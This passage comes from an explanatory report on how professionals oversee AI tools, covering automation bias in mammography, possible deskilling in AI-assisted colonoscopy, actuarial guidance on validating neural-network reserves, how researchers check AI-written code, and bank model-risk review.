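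The arrangement affects the workload too. In MASAI, radiologists sent about the same share of cases to a consensus meeting in both groups (3.8% and 3.7%). When AI replaced a radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD, disagreements needing arbitration rose by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. A clinic that adopts the software but changes who reads what can't count on MASAI's reduction in workload.

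A clinic that copies the procedure exactly still needs a local check, but it can look for the first signs of trouble within weeks, rather than after two years, by checking how the AI's scores are distributed. Transpara's designers meant about a tenth of examinations to receive each score, but only 7.2% of those in MASAI scored 10. Google's mammography system had a similar problem in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). It did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites ran it on live cases without using its results, the data had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

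### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

MASAI's success may seem to conflict with a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. *Automation Bias in Mammography* reports that even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Because the researchers simulated the AI, the experiment is now of little use as a guide to software, but newer studies have found similar effects.

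AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study published in July 2026 and led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations when the readers used AI.

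*Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same ten readers, gives their median experience as 14 years. The 32-point fall is hard to dismiss, even though the study was small and some of the change might come from the order of the sessions, since everyone read without AI first.

The tool's false alarms did less damage. On 14 cases where the tool wrongly marked something, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The marks carried scores, and a low score next to a suspicious area may have reassured the readers. Six of the ten had wanted to recall one woman whose mammogram was normal, but only two did after seeing that the highest score was 35%.

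Experience may protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The very experienced readers stayed at 63%. An expert can examine a mark and dismiss it, but if the AI marks nothing, she has no spot to check and less reason to search.

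AI support did a lot of damage in Chen's study but raised detection in MASAI, probably mainly because Chen's software was wrong more often. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, or 35%. In ordinary use, a good tool misses a smaller share of the cancers that a radiologist could see.

Suppose 100 women have cancers that radiologists might find, and the AI marks 87 of them. If radiologists' sensitivity on the other 13 falls by 32 percentage points, as in Chen's study, they lose about four cancers. They would make up for this if the marks raised their sensitivity on the 87 by about five points. If the AI missed 35 instead, they would lose about 11 cancers and need a gain of about 17 points on the other 65. The same drop in sensitivity on unmarked cancers can therefore outweigh the benefit of the marks in the laboratory but not in the clinic.

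Studies without such a concentration of errors fit this explanation. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes one in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Their overall accuracy was higher with AI, but the study found no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

MASAI's result includes any harm from over-reliance, since the researchers counted every cancer the radiologists missed, whatever the reason. But the result is an average, and some women may be worse off than under double reading even though women as a group are not. A woman whose cancer the AI scores as low risk gets one reader instead of two, and that reader has seen a reassuring score. A programme that adopts the procedure should review its low-scoring interval cancers separately, because the average won't reveal a type of tumour that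 the software consistently scores too low.

### When radiologists reject good advice

More scepticism is not always safer, although the literature on automation bias can give that impression. Dratsch's experiment also contains evidence of under-reliance. When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists rated only 80% to 82% of the mammograms correctly, so they rejected nearly one correct suggestion in five.

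The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Applying each group's results to that mix of right and wrong suggestions gives a rough comparison between accepting every suggestion and having a radiologist review them.

| Radiologists | Accepting every suggestion | After the radiologist's review |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 70% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 70% | 64% |
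| Very experienced | 70% | 71% |

For two of the three groups, adding a human check made the final ratings less accurate. These radiologists also accepted most of the wrong suggestions, so over-reliance and under-reliance occurred together. They had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, and instructing them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed that.

The simple rule for when a check is worth its cost assumed that checking never spoils a correct output. Without that assumption, a check raises accuracy only if

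(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*,

where *a* is the share of the tool's outputs that are right, *w* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and *r* is the share of right outputs she changes to something wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, *w* was 45.5% and *r* was 17.7%. With those figures, their review helps only if the tool is right less than 72% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors must spoil fewer than 2.6% of its correct outputs just to break even. Better tools therefore demand more from the people who check them.

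This arithmetic overstates the case for leaving radiologists out. Dratsch and colleagues used BI-RADS, a graded scale of suspicion, so some wrong ratings may have been only one step from the right one. Radiologists might also reject fewer suggestions from a tool that was right 95% of the time. And some mistakes do more harm than others. A reviewer who causes ten unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer she finds lowers accuracy, but many women would want her to continue. Multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm done by each mistake on that side would account for this.

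In screening, a radiologist also has good reason to reject most of the AI's warnings. Of the 3,800 MASAI examinations that scored 10, at most 11% came from women whose cancer was found at screening or as an interval cancer. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues think this shows how important it is for radiologists to make the final decision. Whether the radiologists showed good judgement or relied too little on the AI depends on how many of those 400 women had cancer.

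People may also challenge a machine more readily than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines the effect of replacing the first of two readers with AI. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8% against 85.0%) despite the second readers' greater willingness to overrule it, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than human readers did at the chosen threshold.

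The threshold and the division of work probably matter more than general advice to be sceptical. In a simulation with Google's system, replacing the second reader with AI raised cancer detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. Real readers may respond to the AI's opinions differently from simulated ones, so a programme would want a trial before making that change.

Screening programmes can at least find out whether their radiologists trust the AI too little or too much. If a clinic records each AI warning that a radiologist rejects and checks what happened to those women two years later, it will know how many cancers were missed because of the rejections. It needs the same record for accepted warnings to learn how often radiologists were wrong to accept them.

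### Whether regular use erodes the skill to judge the tool

A doctor needs much the same skill to overrule an AI reading as to read the image without AI. If regular use of the tool erodes that skill, she will get worse at catching its errors while depending on it more.

The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, or growths, in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared how often 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

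| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the doctors began using AI, their detection rate without it was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experts with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and most of them got worse at detection without AI.

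But the study was observational, and the periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, which limits how well any adjustment can correct for differences between the patients. They add that rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean.

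The last row of the table also gives reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, but here doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something about the patients or the work had changed.

Even if the decline is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues discount other changes over time by arguing that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over a few months. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. The researchers' explanation is that doctors used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The study can't distinguish a lapse in attention, which might disappear after a few days without the tool, from a lost skill, which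 would take practice to recover.

Other doctors disagreed about what to do. In a letter published under the study's own title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) warn against retreating from AI. They argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as inspecting blind spots. They think this is unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might learn to look for the AI's marks and never develop an expert's way of searching.

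Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, is more hopeful and calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

The Polish results also raise the possibility that trials like MASAI make AI look better than it is. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, they will find fewer cancers in the control group, whose scans they read without AI. MASAI's radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Detection in the control group was 5.1 per 1,000 for the first 80,033 women and 5.0 for the whole trial. That implies roughly 4.5 per 1,000 among the later women, but this estimate rests on fewer than 60 cancers, so the drop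 could easily be chance. It gives little reason to think that the radiologists had got worse, though it can't rule that out.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. That seems sensible even though the evidence for deskilling is weak, provided the clinic measures unaided performance before introducing the tool. A colonoscopy clinic may worry that patients get a worse examination on AI-off days. Radiologists in breast screening can avoid this problem by practising on old mammograms from women whose outcomes the clinic already knows. They can also find out the same day which cancers they missed.

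## Actuaries using techniques that are new to them

An actuary who uses a neural network to set an insurer's reserves may have decades of experience with reserves but none with neural networks, so she can't easily tell whether the network is sound. A radiologist who doubts an AI tool, by contrast, can look at the mammogram herself.

A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for claims it has not finished paying. Actuaries often estimate it with the chain-ladder method. They arrange past claims in a triangle, by the year of the accident and the time since then, and assume that recent claims will develop as older ones did. An actuary can follow every step of this method in a spreadsheet. A neural network learns from past claims by adjusting many internal numbers, few of which mean anything to a reader.

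The final cost of the claims may take years to emerge, and until then the insurer won't know which method's estimate was closer. A randomised trial like the Swedish one would not shorten the wait, because the insurer can already apply both methods to the same claims.

### The guide and the duties behind it

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) regulates the UK profession. Its *Ethical and professional guidance on Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers members who work with methods outside their training. The guide adds no obligations, but it is based on binding duties. Most of them come from *The Actuaries' Code* (2025), in which "must" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" allows justified exceptions. The duty to consider a review comes from a separate IFoA standard, *APS X2* (2026).

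| Subject | Binding duty | Suggestion for AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Must have an appropriate level of knowledge and skill | Understand the model well enough to identify material risks |
| Outside help | Must consider whether the work needs input from other specialists | Work with people who know the technique, or get training |
| Responsibility | Must show clearly that they take responsibility for their work | Agree who answers for the data, assumptions, models and advice |
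| Review | Must consider whether someone should review the work | Choose a reviewer who knows the technique, even if that person is not an actuary |
| Communication | Must take reasonable steps to be accurate and not misleading | Explain the method's risks and limits in a form the user will understand |
| Speaking up | Must take reasonable steps to tell users about substantial issues; should speak up about unethical or unlawful conduct | Raise concerns about a model's reliability, fairness or oversight |

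For technical work in the UK, members must also follow TAS 100, a standard set by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). It requires them to understand the models they use and make sure those models are fit for purpose. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) explains how this applies to machine learning.

The advice on reviewers is probably the most useful item in the table. The IFoA advises finding another reviewer if the proposed one doesn't know the AI side of the project. A firm would naturally choose its most senior actuary, but that person may never have trained a neural network and may be able to judge only whether the result looks plausible.

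The IFoA's guide is less clear about how much the actuary herself must understand. The IFoA lists "sufficient understanding" to identify material risks among its examples of competence, but also says that a model's design and output should be readily interpretable. Few neural networks meet that standard, yet one of the guide's case studies is about adopting one.

### A reserve that comes out 10% lower

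In that case study, a reserving manager at an insurer that sells to individuals has developed a neural network that estimates reserves about 10% lower than the current method does. The manager is confident in it. The finance director is sceptical because earlier reviews have often ended with higher reserves, and worries about losing credibility with the board.

The IFoA asks how the manager might convince the director, which is a poor starting point because nobody knows yet who is right. If reviews keep raising the reserves, the current method's estimates may already be too low, and the new method's are lower still. The manager's team also built the network, so the manager has a stake in it.

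Suppose the current method estimates claims at £100 million and the network estimates them at £90 million. Switching to the network would add £10 million to this year's profit before tax. If the claims cost £100 million, the insurer would have to find the extra £10 million later, perhaps after paying it out to shareholders. If they cost £90 million, staying with the current method would tie up £10 million unnecessarily.

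The IFoA suggests a parallel run, in which the reserve is calculated both ways each quarter for a period and the differences are explained. The manager might find that £7 million of the gap comes from injury claims, which the network predicts will settle for less. The disagreement is then about injury claims rather than neural networks, so the claims staff may be able to help. A parallel run also shows whether the network's figure is stable from quarter to quarter.

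It takes much longer to show which method is right. Suppose the two methods forecast these payments, in millions of pounds:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| Neural network | 29 | 23 | 17 | 13 | 8 | 90 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

In the first year the forecasts differ by only £1 million, and a few unusually large claims could hide that difference. A company that switches after a year without apparent problems has tested only a tenth of the total difference between the forecasts. The IFoA says a parallel run could build confidence in the new model, but in this case it could easily make the company overconfident.

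Back-testing avoids the wait by using old claims whose cost the insurer now knows. The team gives each method only the data that existed at a past date, such as the end of 2018, and compares the estimates with what the insurer went on to pay. Suppose the chain ladder estimated £80 million, the network estimated £73 million, and the claims cost £84 million. The chain ladder was then £4 million too low and the network £11 million too low. The same pattern at several dates would show that the finance director was right. If the network came closer each time, that would be the best evidence in its favour.

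For a back-test to be valid, the team has to retrain the network for each date using only the data available by then. Otherwise the network will look accurate for the same reason the first sepsis model did. If the team tried 20 designs and kept the one with the best back-test, it needs to test that design again on dates it didn't use in making the choice. The dates also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because the reserves at the end of 2018 and 2019, for example, cover many of the same claims.

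Peer review can find faults that don't show up in the totals. A machine-learning specialist might notice that later payments had leaked into the training data. A reserving specialist might know that the insurer began settling small claims faster in 2024, which could lead the network to treat fast settlement as a sign of low cost. In a similar example from the FRC, the actuary appoints one reviewer of each kind and agrees the scope with both. The reviewers should also talk to each other, because the reserving specialist may not realise that the change in settlement speed affects the network.

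The case for bringing in reviewers from outside the team is less clear. LCP, a consultancy, told the IFoA during a consultation on its review standard that someone who knows the client's history can be more valuable than an independent reviewer. That is plausible for spotting a change in how claims settle, but less so for judging a network that the same person helped to choose.

Finally, the IFoA suggests asking whether expert judgement would support the lower reserve, regardless of the technique used. If there are 10,000 open claims, £90 million implies an average of £9,000 each instead of £10,000. A cheaper repair contract might explain the difference. If nobody can think of a reason, that counts against the network, but not decisively, because networks are used to find patterns that people miss. Experts who have seen £100 million every quarter may also treat it as normal. They could guard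 against this by writing down a plausible range before seeing either figure.

The manager could leave £100 million in the accounts for now, write down which back-test results would justify a switch, and try the network first on claims that settle within months, such as those for broken windscreens. Good results there would be only weak evidence that the network works on injury claims, but the insurer would have those results within the year.

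### When the two methods agree

Both methods learn from the same past claims, so they could agree and both be wrong. If the network had also produced £100 million, the finance director would probably have been reassured. But suppose claims costs rose by 3% a year in that data and will rise by 8% a year from now on. Each payment in the chain-ladder forecast is then multiplied by (1.08 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ, where *t* is the year of payment, and the total comes to about £113 million. Both forecasts would be £13 million too low, and comparing them would not have revealed the shortfall.

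Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of giving an estimate that is at least £10 million too low. If their errors are independent, the chance that both estimates are that far too low is 4%. If every such error comes from something the methods share, such as the data, the chance is still 20%, and the second method gives no extra protection against it.

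An alternative model can still reveal other mistakes. The FRC lists reproducing a model's output with another model as a common way to validate it. If a colleague rebuilds the chain ladder from scratch and also gets £100 million, the original spreadsheet probably has no formula errors, but its assumptions could still be wrong. To test those, the insurer needs evidence from outside its claims history, such as current repair prices or the claims handlers' own estimates for open cases.

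Averaging the results when methods disagree has the same weakness. With 8% inflation, a compromise reserve of £95 million is less accurate than the higher of the two figures.

### What the FRC adds

The FRC's guidance, which it describes as persuasive, not prescriptive, is more specific than the IFoA's about what understanding a model involves. An actuary can review the model's code and parameters directly or, if it is too complex for that, use other techniques to analyse how it reaches its results. If she still doesn't understand it, she may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and may have to reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose, even if it seems to predict well.

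In one of the FRC's examples, an actuary compares five models for pricing motor insurance. One is the existing generalised linear model (GLM), in which she can see the effect of each factor, such as a driver's age.

| Accuracy rank | Model | Explainable after analysis | Understandable on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Complex model 1 | Medium | Low |
| 2 | Complex model 4 | Medium | Medium |
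| 3 | Complex model 2 | High | Low |
| 4 | Complex model 3 | High | Medium |
| 5 | Existing GLM | High | High |

She recommends model 3, which ranks only fourth for accuracy. She rules out models 1 and 4 because the committee that approves prices needs a model as explainable as the one it has. Model 2 is more accurate than model 3 but depends more on extra analysis, which has its own flaws. For instance, Shapley values divide a prediction among the factors behind it, but they assume the factors are independent, and a driver's age and years of experience plainly aren't.

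This is a sensible way to decide, but it has two weaknesses. Rankings don't show the size of the differences, so the committee can't tell whether it is giving up 1% of accuracy or 20%. The actuary also rates explainability partly by whether the model's behaviour seems reasonable, a test that would pass a model that repeats the profession's mistakes and might fail one whose surprising results are correct.

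The FRC also describes how to test whether a model is stable, although a stable model can still give wrong results. To test a neural network that estimates mortality, the actuary retrains it on different data with similar trends, varies its settings and changes the weight on deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic, then checks whether the results change more than they should. In the reserving example, retraining the network from a different random starting point might change the reserve from £90 million to £96 million. Most of the gap with the chain ladder estimate would then be within the random variation from training.

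Some models keep updating while in use, which makes an earlier approval less meaningful. For a reserving network that does this, the FRC has the actuary set a range of acceptable outputs, define what would stop the updates, and keep the records needed to restore an earlier version.

### Actuaries and accountants who use language models

Checking is easier when an authoritative source exists. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, advises accountants in *Using AI with confidence* (Hearn, 2026) to treat AI output as a starting point and check every technical claim against a trusted source, such as the accounting and tax library that staff at member firms can use for free. This advice resembles the lawyers' duty to check. It suits a question about a tax rule but can't help with the £90 million reserve, because no library contains the right figure.

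In another of the IFoA's case studies, a pensions actuary uses a language model to write up client meetings and to help review advice before it goes out. The IFoA asks whether the model has replaced a step that a person used to perform and, if so, what makes the actuary comfortable that the advice still meets professional standards. This is a good question because a firm may count the model's review as a second opinion without measuring how many errors it finds.

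In another case, an AI agent extracts data, runs calculations and drafts reports for a life insurer. The IFoA recommends that experienced actuaries review all its inputs and outputs. It also suggests including junior actuaries in the review, so that they still learn to spot errors now that the agent does the work they used to learn from. That may be good training, but the firm shouldn't count it as a safeguard, because inexperienced reviewers may miss most of a tool's errors, as Dratsch's radiologists did.

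### How researchers check code they did not write

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides evidence of what people do with an unfamiliar technique in practice, as opposed to what guidance recommends. It studies scientists who program, many of whom, like the reserving manager, are experts in their subject who have to rely on technical work outside it.

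In a summer 2025 survey, researchers described one recent task they had used an AI tool for, explained how they had decided the result was acceptable, and rated their confidence. O'Brien and her two colleagues found 506 of the 527 accounts usable and sorted them into categories. Nearly all the respondents worked in the US, 41% were student research assistants, and half had programmed for six years or less.

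| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Used own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review | 2.0% |
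| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Code that runs without an error can still give a wrong answer. Suppose an actuary asks an AI tool for code that matches claims to policies, and the code silently drops the 4% of claims with no policy number. If those claims are of average size, a reserve that should be £100 million comes out at £96 million.

How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a chart can see whether she got them. Among the 88 people who used AI to fix faulty code, 31 mentioned no check except running it. Running the code shows whether the error message has gone, but not whether the repair broke something else. People who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing were more careful, and only seven of 59 relied on running the code alone.

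O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the user and the tool. Running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI for an explanation all stay inside that exchange. A hand calculation, a reference version of the code or another person's review brings in evidence that is at least partly independent. At most a fifth of accounts mentioned any of four such checks: consulting documentation or published work, comparing with a known result, checking by hand and asking a colleague.

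Independent checks need not take much work. One researcher made two small files with obvious right answers and ran the code on those first. An actuary could do the same with ten invented claims, including one with no policy number.

Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation had no detectable link to which checks they reported or how many. It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task without it (0.30). A manager who asks "Are you confident in this?" may therefore learn more about her colleague's confidence in the software than about what he checked.

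The figures probably understate what people did. Respondents wrote short answers from memory, and the study counted "I tested it" as running the code unless they clearly meant automated tests. About a third said they regularly used code review, so some may have had the code reviewed later without mentioning it. Others may have exaggerated their diligence. The study didn't test whether any of the code was right, so it can't show that these checks were inadequate. Most respondents were not yet using agents that run and test code themselves.

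Actuaries may do better, since TAS 100 requires controls and testing that a university laboratory may lack. But the required tests may still be poor, and an actuary who asks an AI tool for a short piece of code may not think of the code as a model that needs governance.

### Is "sufficient understanding" too vague?

A critic could say this guidance lets actuaries set their own standard. The IFoA wants "sufficient" understanding and the Code requires an "appropriate" level of knowledge, but *Section 4*, the IFoA's guidance on competence, leaves each member to decide what is appropriate when moving into a new field. An actuary who doesn't understand neural networks will struggle to tell which risks she has missed, so she may sincerely conclude that she understands enough. The IFoA's *RPD Toolkit*, a set of questions for discussing a member's professional development, includes one about how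 confident she feels in her knowledge of AI. Judging by the researchers' answers, her confidence would be weak evidence of what she had checked.

A vague standard is also hard to enforce. If the reserve turns out £10 million too low, a disciplinary panel has to decide whether the actuary understood the network well enough two years earlier, and it will be tempted to judge by the result.

The best reply is that a panel unable to measure her understanding can still examine what she did. The Code requires her to consider whether the work needs a specialist, and TAS 100 requires her to document the model's limitations and testing. An actuary with no record of either has a problem, even if the reserve proved accurate. The IFoA's *Guidance to support the principles and amplifications in the Actuaries' Code* (2025) adds that members who depart from its suggestions should be able to explain and justify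 doing so, and that disciplinary proceedings may take the guidance into account. A more precise rule would probably be worse. A list of required tests for neural networks would be excessive for a minor tool, miss the weaknesses of the next technique and encourage people to stop testing once they had completed the list.

This makes the standard enforceable against an actuary who did nothing, but it doesn't help a conscientious one tell whether she has done enough. She could ask someone who knows neural networks to list the main ways this one could fail, and compare that list with her own. She could also predict, before running the model, how the reserve will change if claims settle two months faster or the average claim costs 5% more. If she can't predict even the direction of the change, or is wrong and can't find out why, she doesn't understand the model well enough to sign off the result.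 Neither the IFoA nor the FRC requires this exercise, but it would take an afternoon and leave a record that someone else could assess.

The IFoA says that an actuary who lacks the skills for a piece of work may be able to get training or work with someone more experienced, or she may have to turn the work down and recommend someone better qualified. A tight budget does not justify incomplete advice.

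Turning the work down can also be risky. The Actuaries Institute's *Is AI Making it Easier or Harder to be a Professional?*, written for actuaries in Australia, suggests that competence in some areas of practice may already require using AI. If the network predicts claims better, an actuary who rejects it because she never learned how it works is under-relying on it, and the insurer will keep setting aside £10 million that it doesn't need.

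## Banks that assign the challenge to independent reviewers

US bank supervisors expect a bank to have independent reviewers examine its important models, and to give them enough authority to get a model changed or withdrawn. A loan officer can then use a model she can't evaluate, as long as someone else at the bank has evaluated it. By contrast, an actuary who isn't sure she understands a neural network well enough has to rely mostly on her own judgement.

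The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management in April 2011. In its covering letter, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called the guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the text in 2017. A later copy of the FDIC's version is titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

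All three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version keeps effective challenge but is looser on most other points and leaves out generative AI. The 2011 text still explains more fully how challenge is supposed to work.

### Incentives, competence and influence

Effective challenge depends on three conditions. Reviewers need *incentives* to find faults, which usually means they didn't build the model, don't use it and won't lose money if it fails the review. They need the *competence* to analyse the model, including some knowledge of the business it serves. And they need *influence*, so that someone acts on what they find.

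Suppose a bank lends $200 million to small businesses, relying on a model that predicts 2% of the money will default within a year. In fact 4% does. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, it loses $4 million instead of $2 million. The developers had used data from years when government support kept weak businesses alive, which a reviewer could have discovered before the bank used the model. The review could still fail in several ways:

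- The reviewer reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on the volume of loans. She notices the unusual years but calls them a minor limitation. She lacks the incentive.
- An auditor with no stake in lending does the review. He confirms that the documents are complete and signed, but doesn't realise that the choice of years matters. He lacks the competence.
- An outside statistician finds the problem and recommends suspending the model. The head of lending thanks her and promises to consider it at the next redesign, in 18 months. She lacks the influence.

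The bank's files would show a completed review in every case. To tell whether reviewers have influence, the agencies suggested in 2011 looking for cases where the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation. That is a better test than job titles, but the result can be ambiguous. If a team has approved 40 models in a row, the models may be excellent or the reviewers may be timid. The bank could find out by planting a fault in a test copy of a model, as the Pakistani researchers did with ChatGPT's recommendations, and checking whether the reviewers find it and whether anyone responds.

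The agencies also explained why a bank shouldn't leave the challenge to a model's users. Users tend to question only the parts that affect their own results or pay, and they are less likely to question an output that benefits them. A lending manager will soon complain about a model that rejects good customers. But if it approves customers who won't repay, his figures will look excellent at first, and he may not notice the problem until they stop paying.

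### Whether experience can calibrate users

If users learned from experience when to trust a model, independent reviewers would matter less. Six longitudinal studies of corporate credit ratings tested how reliance changes with practice. Kyootai Lee of Sogang University and three colleagues summarise them in *The Confidence Equation*, published by the Journal of Management Studies.

Participants worked through 30 rounds in three sessions. In each round they estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's suggestion and could then revise their estimate. One version of the AI used only company data, while another learned from the user's patterns. Participants also received feedback on their accuracy and the AI's.

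Average accuracy rose from session to session, and people came to rely more on the AI's advice. Their first estimates, made before they saw the advice, also moved closer to the AI's. But most people still settled on a figure between their own and the AI's. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results. The summary omits the number of participants and the size of the accuracy gain, so it's unclear whether the improvement would matter to a bank.

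The researchers conclude that people learn how much to rely on their own intuition and how much on the machine. Their results could also come from people moving towards the answers of an AI that was better than they were. In an invented example, an analyst rates 80 established companies and 20 new ones, and the AI is good at rating only the established ones. The figures are average errors in points.

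| | Established companies | New companies | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follows the AI every time | 4 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Follows the AI only on established companies | 4 | 10 | 5.2 |

An analyst who follows the AI every time becomes more accurate overall, but her errors on new companies double. Only the analyst in the last row has calibrated her trust. The two rates of appropriate reliance would distinguish these analysts, but the summary includes neither. People who adjusted further towards the AI made smaller errors, but this doesn't show that they calibrated their trust, because it would happen with any AI that was better on average.

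The change in first estimates could be good if people learned from the AI how to rate companies. But if an analyst's first estimate already imitates the AI's, comparing the two is less likely to reveal the AI's mistakes, so deciding before seeing the advice becomes a weaker safeguard.

In some rounds, participants also saw the company's credit score from the year before. They were much more likely to follow the AI when its suggestion was close to that score. A real credit model would probably use last year's score as an input, so a match between the two would be only weak evidence that the suggestion was right.

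The participants may have become better calibrated, but they had prompt feedback, which loan officers rarely get. Independent reviewers also have to wait for results, but they can compare thousands of old loans at once.

### The three parts of a validation

**Soundness of the method.** Before the bank uses a model, the reviewers examine its design, assumptions and data, and compare it with other approaches. In the small-business example, they would ask which years the data came from and whether those borrowers resembled the bank's own. They change the inputs slightly to check that the output responds sensibly. If a borrower's debt rises by 5%, the predicted chance of default should rise a little. If the prediction falls or triples, the model may be unstable. They also try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working.

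A neural network's design is difficult to review because it gives the reviewer little theory to assess. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical for some models.

While the model is in use, the bank keeps checking that the input data are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. It also compares the model's output with another model's. Close agreement is some evidence that the model is sound, but the agencies warned in 2011 that it can give a false sense of comfort, as it could have with the two reserving methods.

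The bank should also record every time staff override the model. If loan officers approve borrowers to whom the model gave a 10% chance of default, and only 3% default, the officers are using information missing from the model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, suggest that the model needs revision. This evidence is one-sided, though, because when an officer rejects an applicant the model would have accepted, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

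Reviewers can compare the model's predictions with outcomes. If the model predicts that 2% of 1,000 loans will default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If the loans are independent, chance alone would usually produce between 11 and 29, so 40 would be strong evidence against the model. In a recession many borrowers default together, so the realistic range is wider, and the reviewers have to judge whether the model was wrong or the year was unusual.

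With 100 loans, the test is much weaker. The bank would expect two defaults, and would see four or more about one time in seven even if the model were right. A small lender could therefore use a model for years without noticing that it predicts half the true default rate.

For long loans, the agencies advised watching for early signs, such as missed payments in the first few months, but not substituting them for the full comparison.

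Under the 2011 guidance, a bank whose validation found significant deficiencies in a model was supposed to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone had fixed them. Risk-control staff could grant temporary exceptions, but with limits on the model's use and a deadline for finishing the validation, since an exception without a deadline can easily become permanent.

### Models whose workings the supplier withholds

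A bank that buys a model often can't see its code or data. Under the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance, the bank was still responsible for validating its own use of the product. The supplier was supposed to provide evidence of how it had developed the model, its test results, and a clear statement of where the model's use might cause problems. The bank was supposed to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the output with other models, and tracking results among its own customers, as hospitals did with the sepsis alert.

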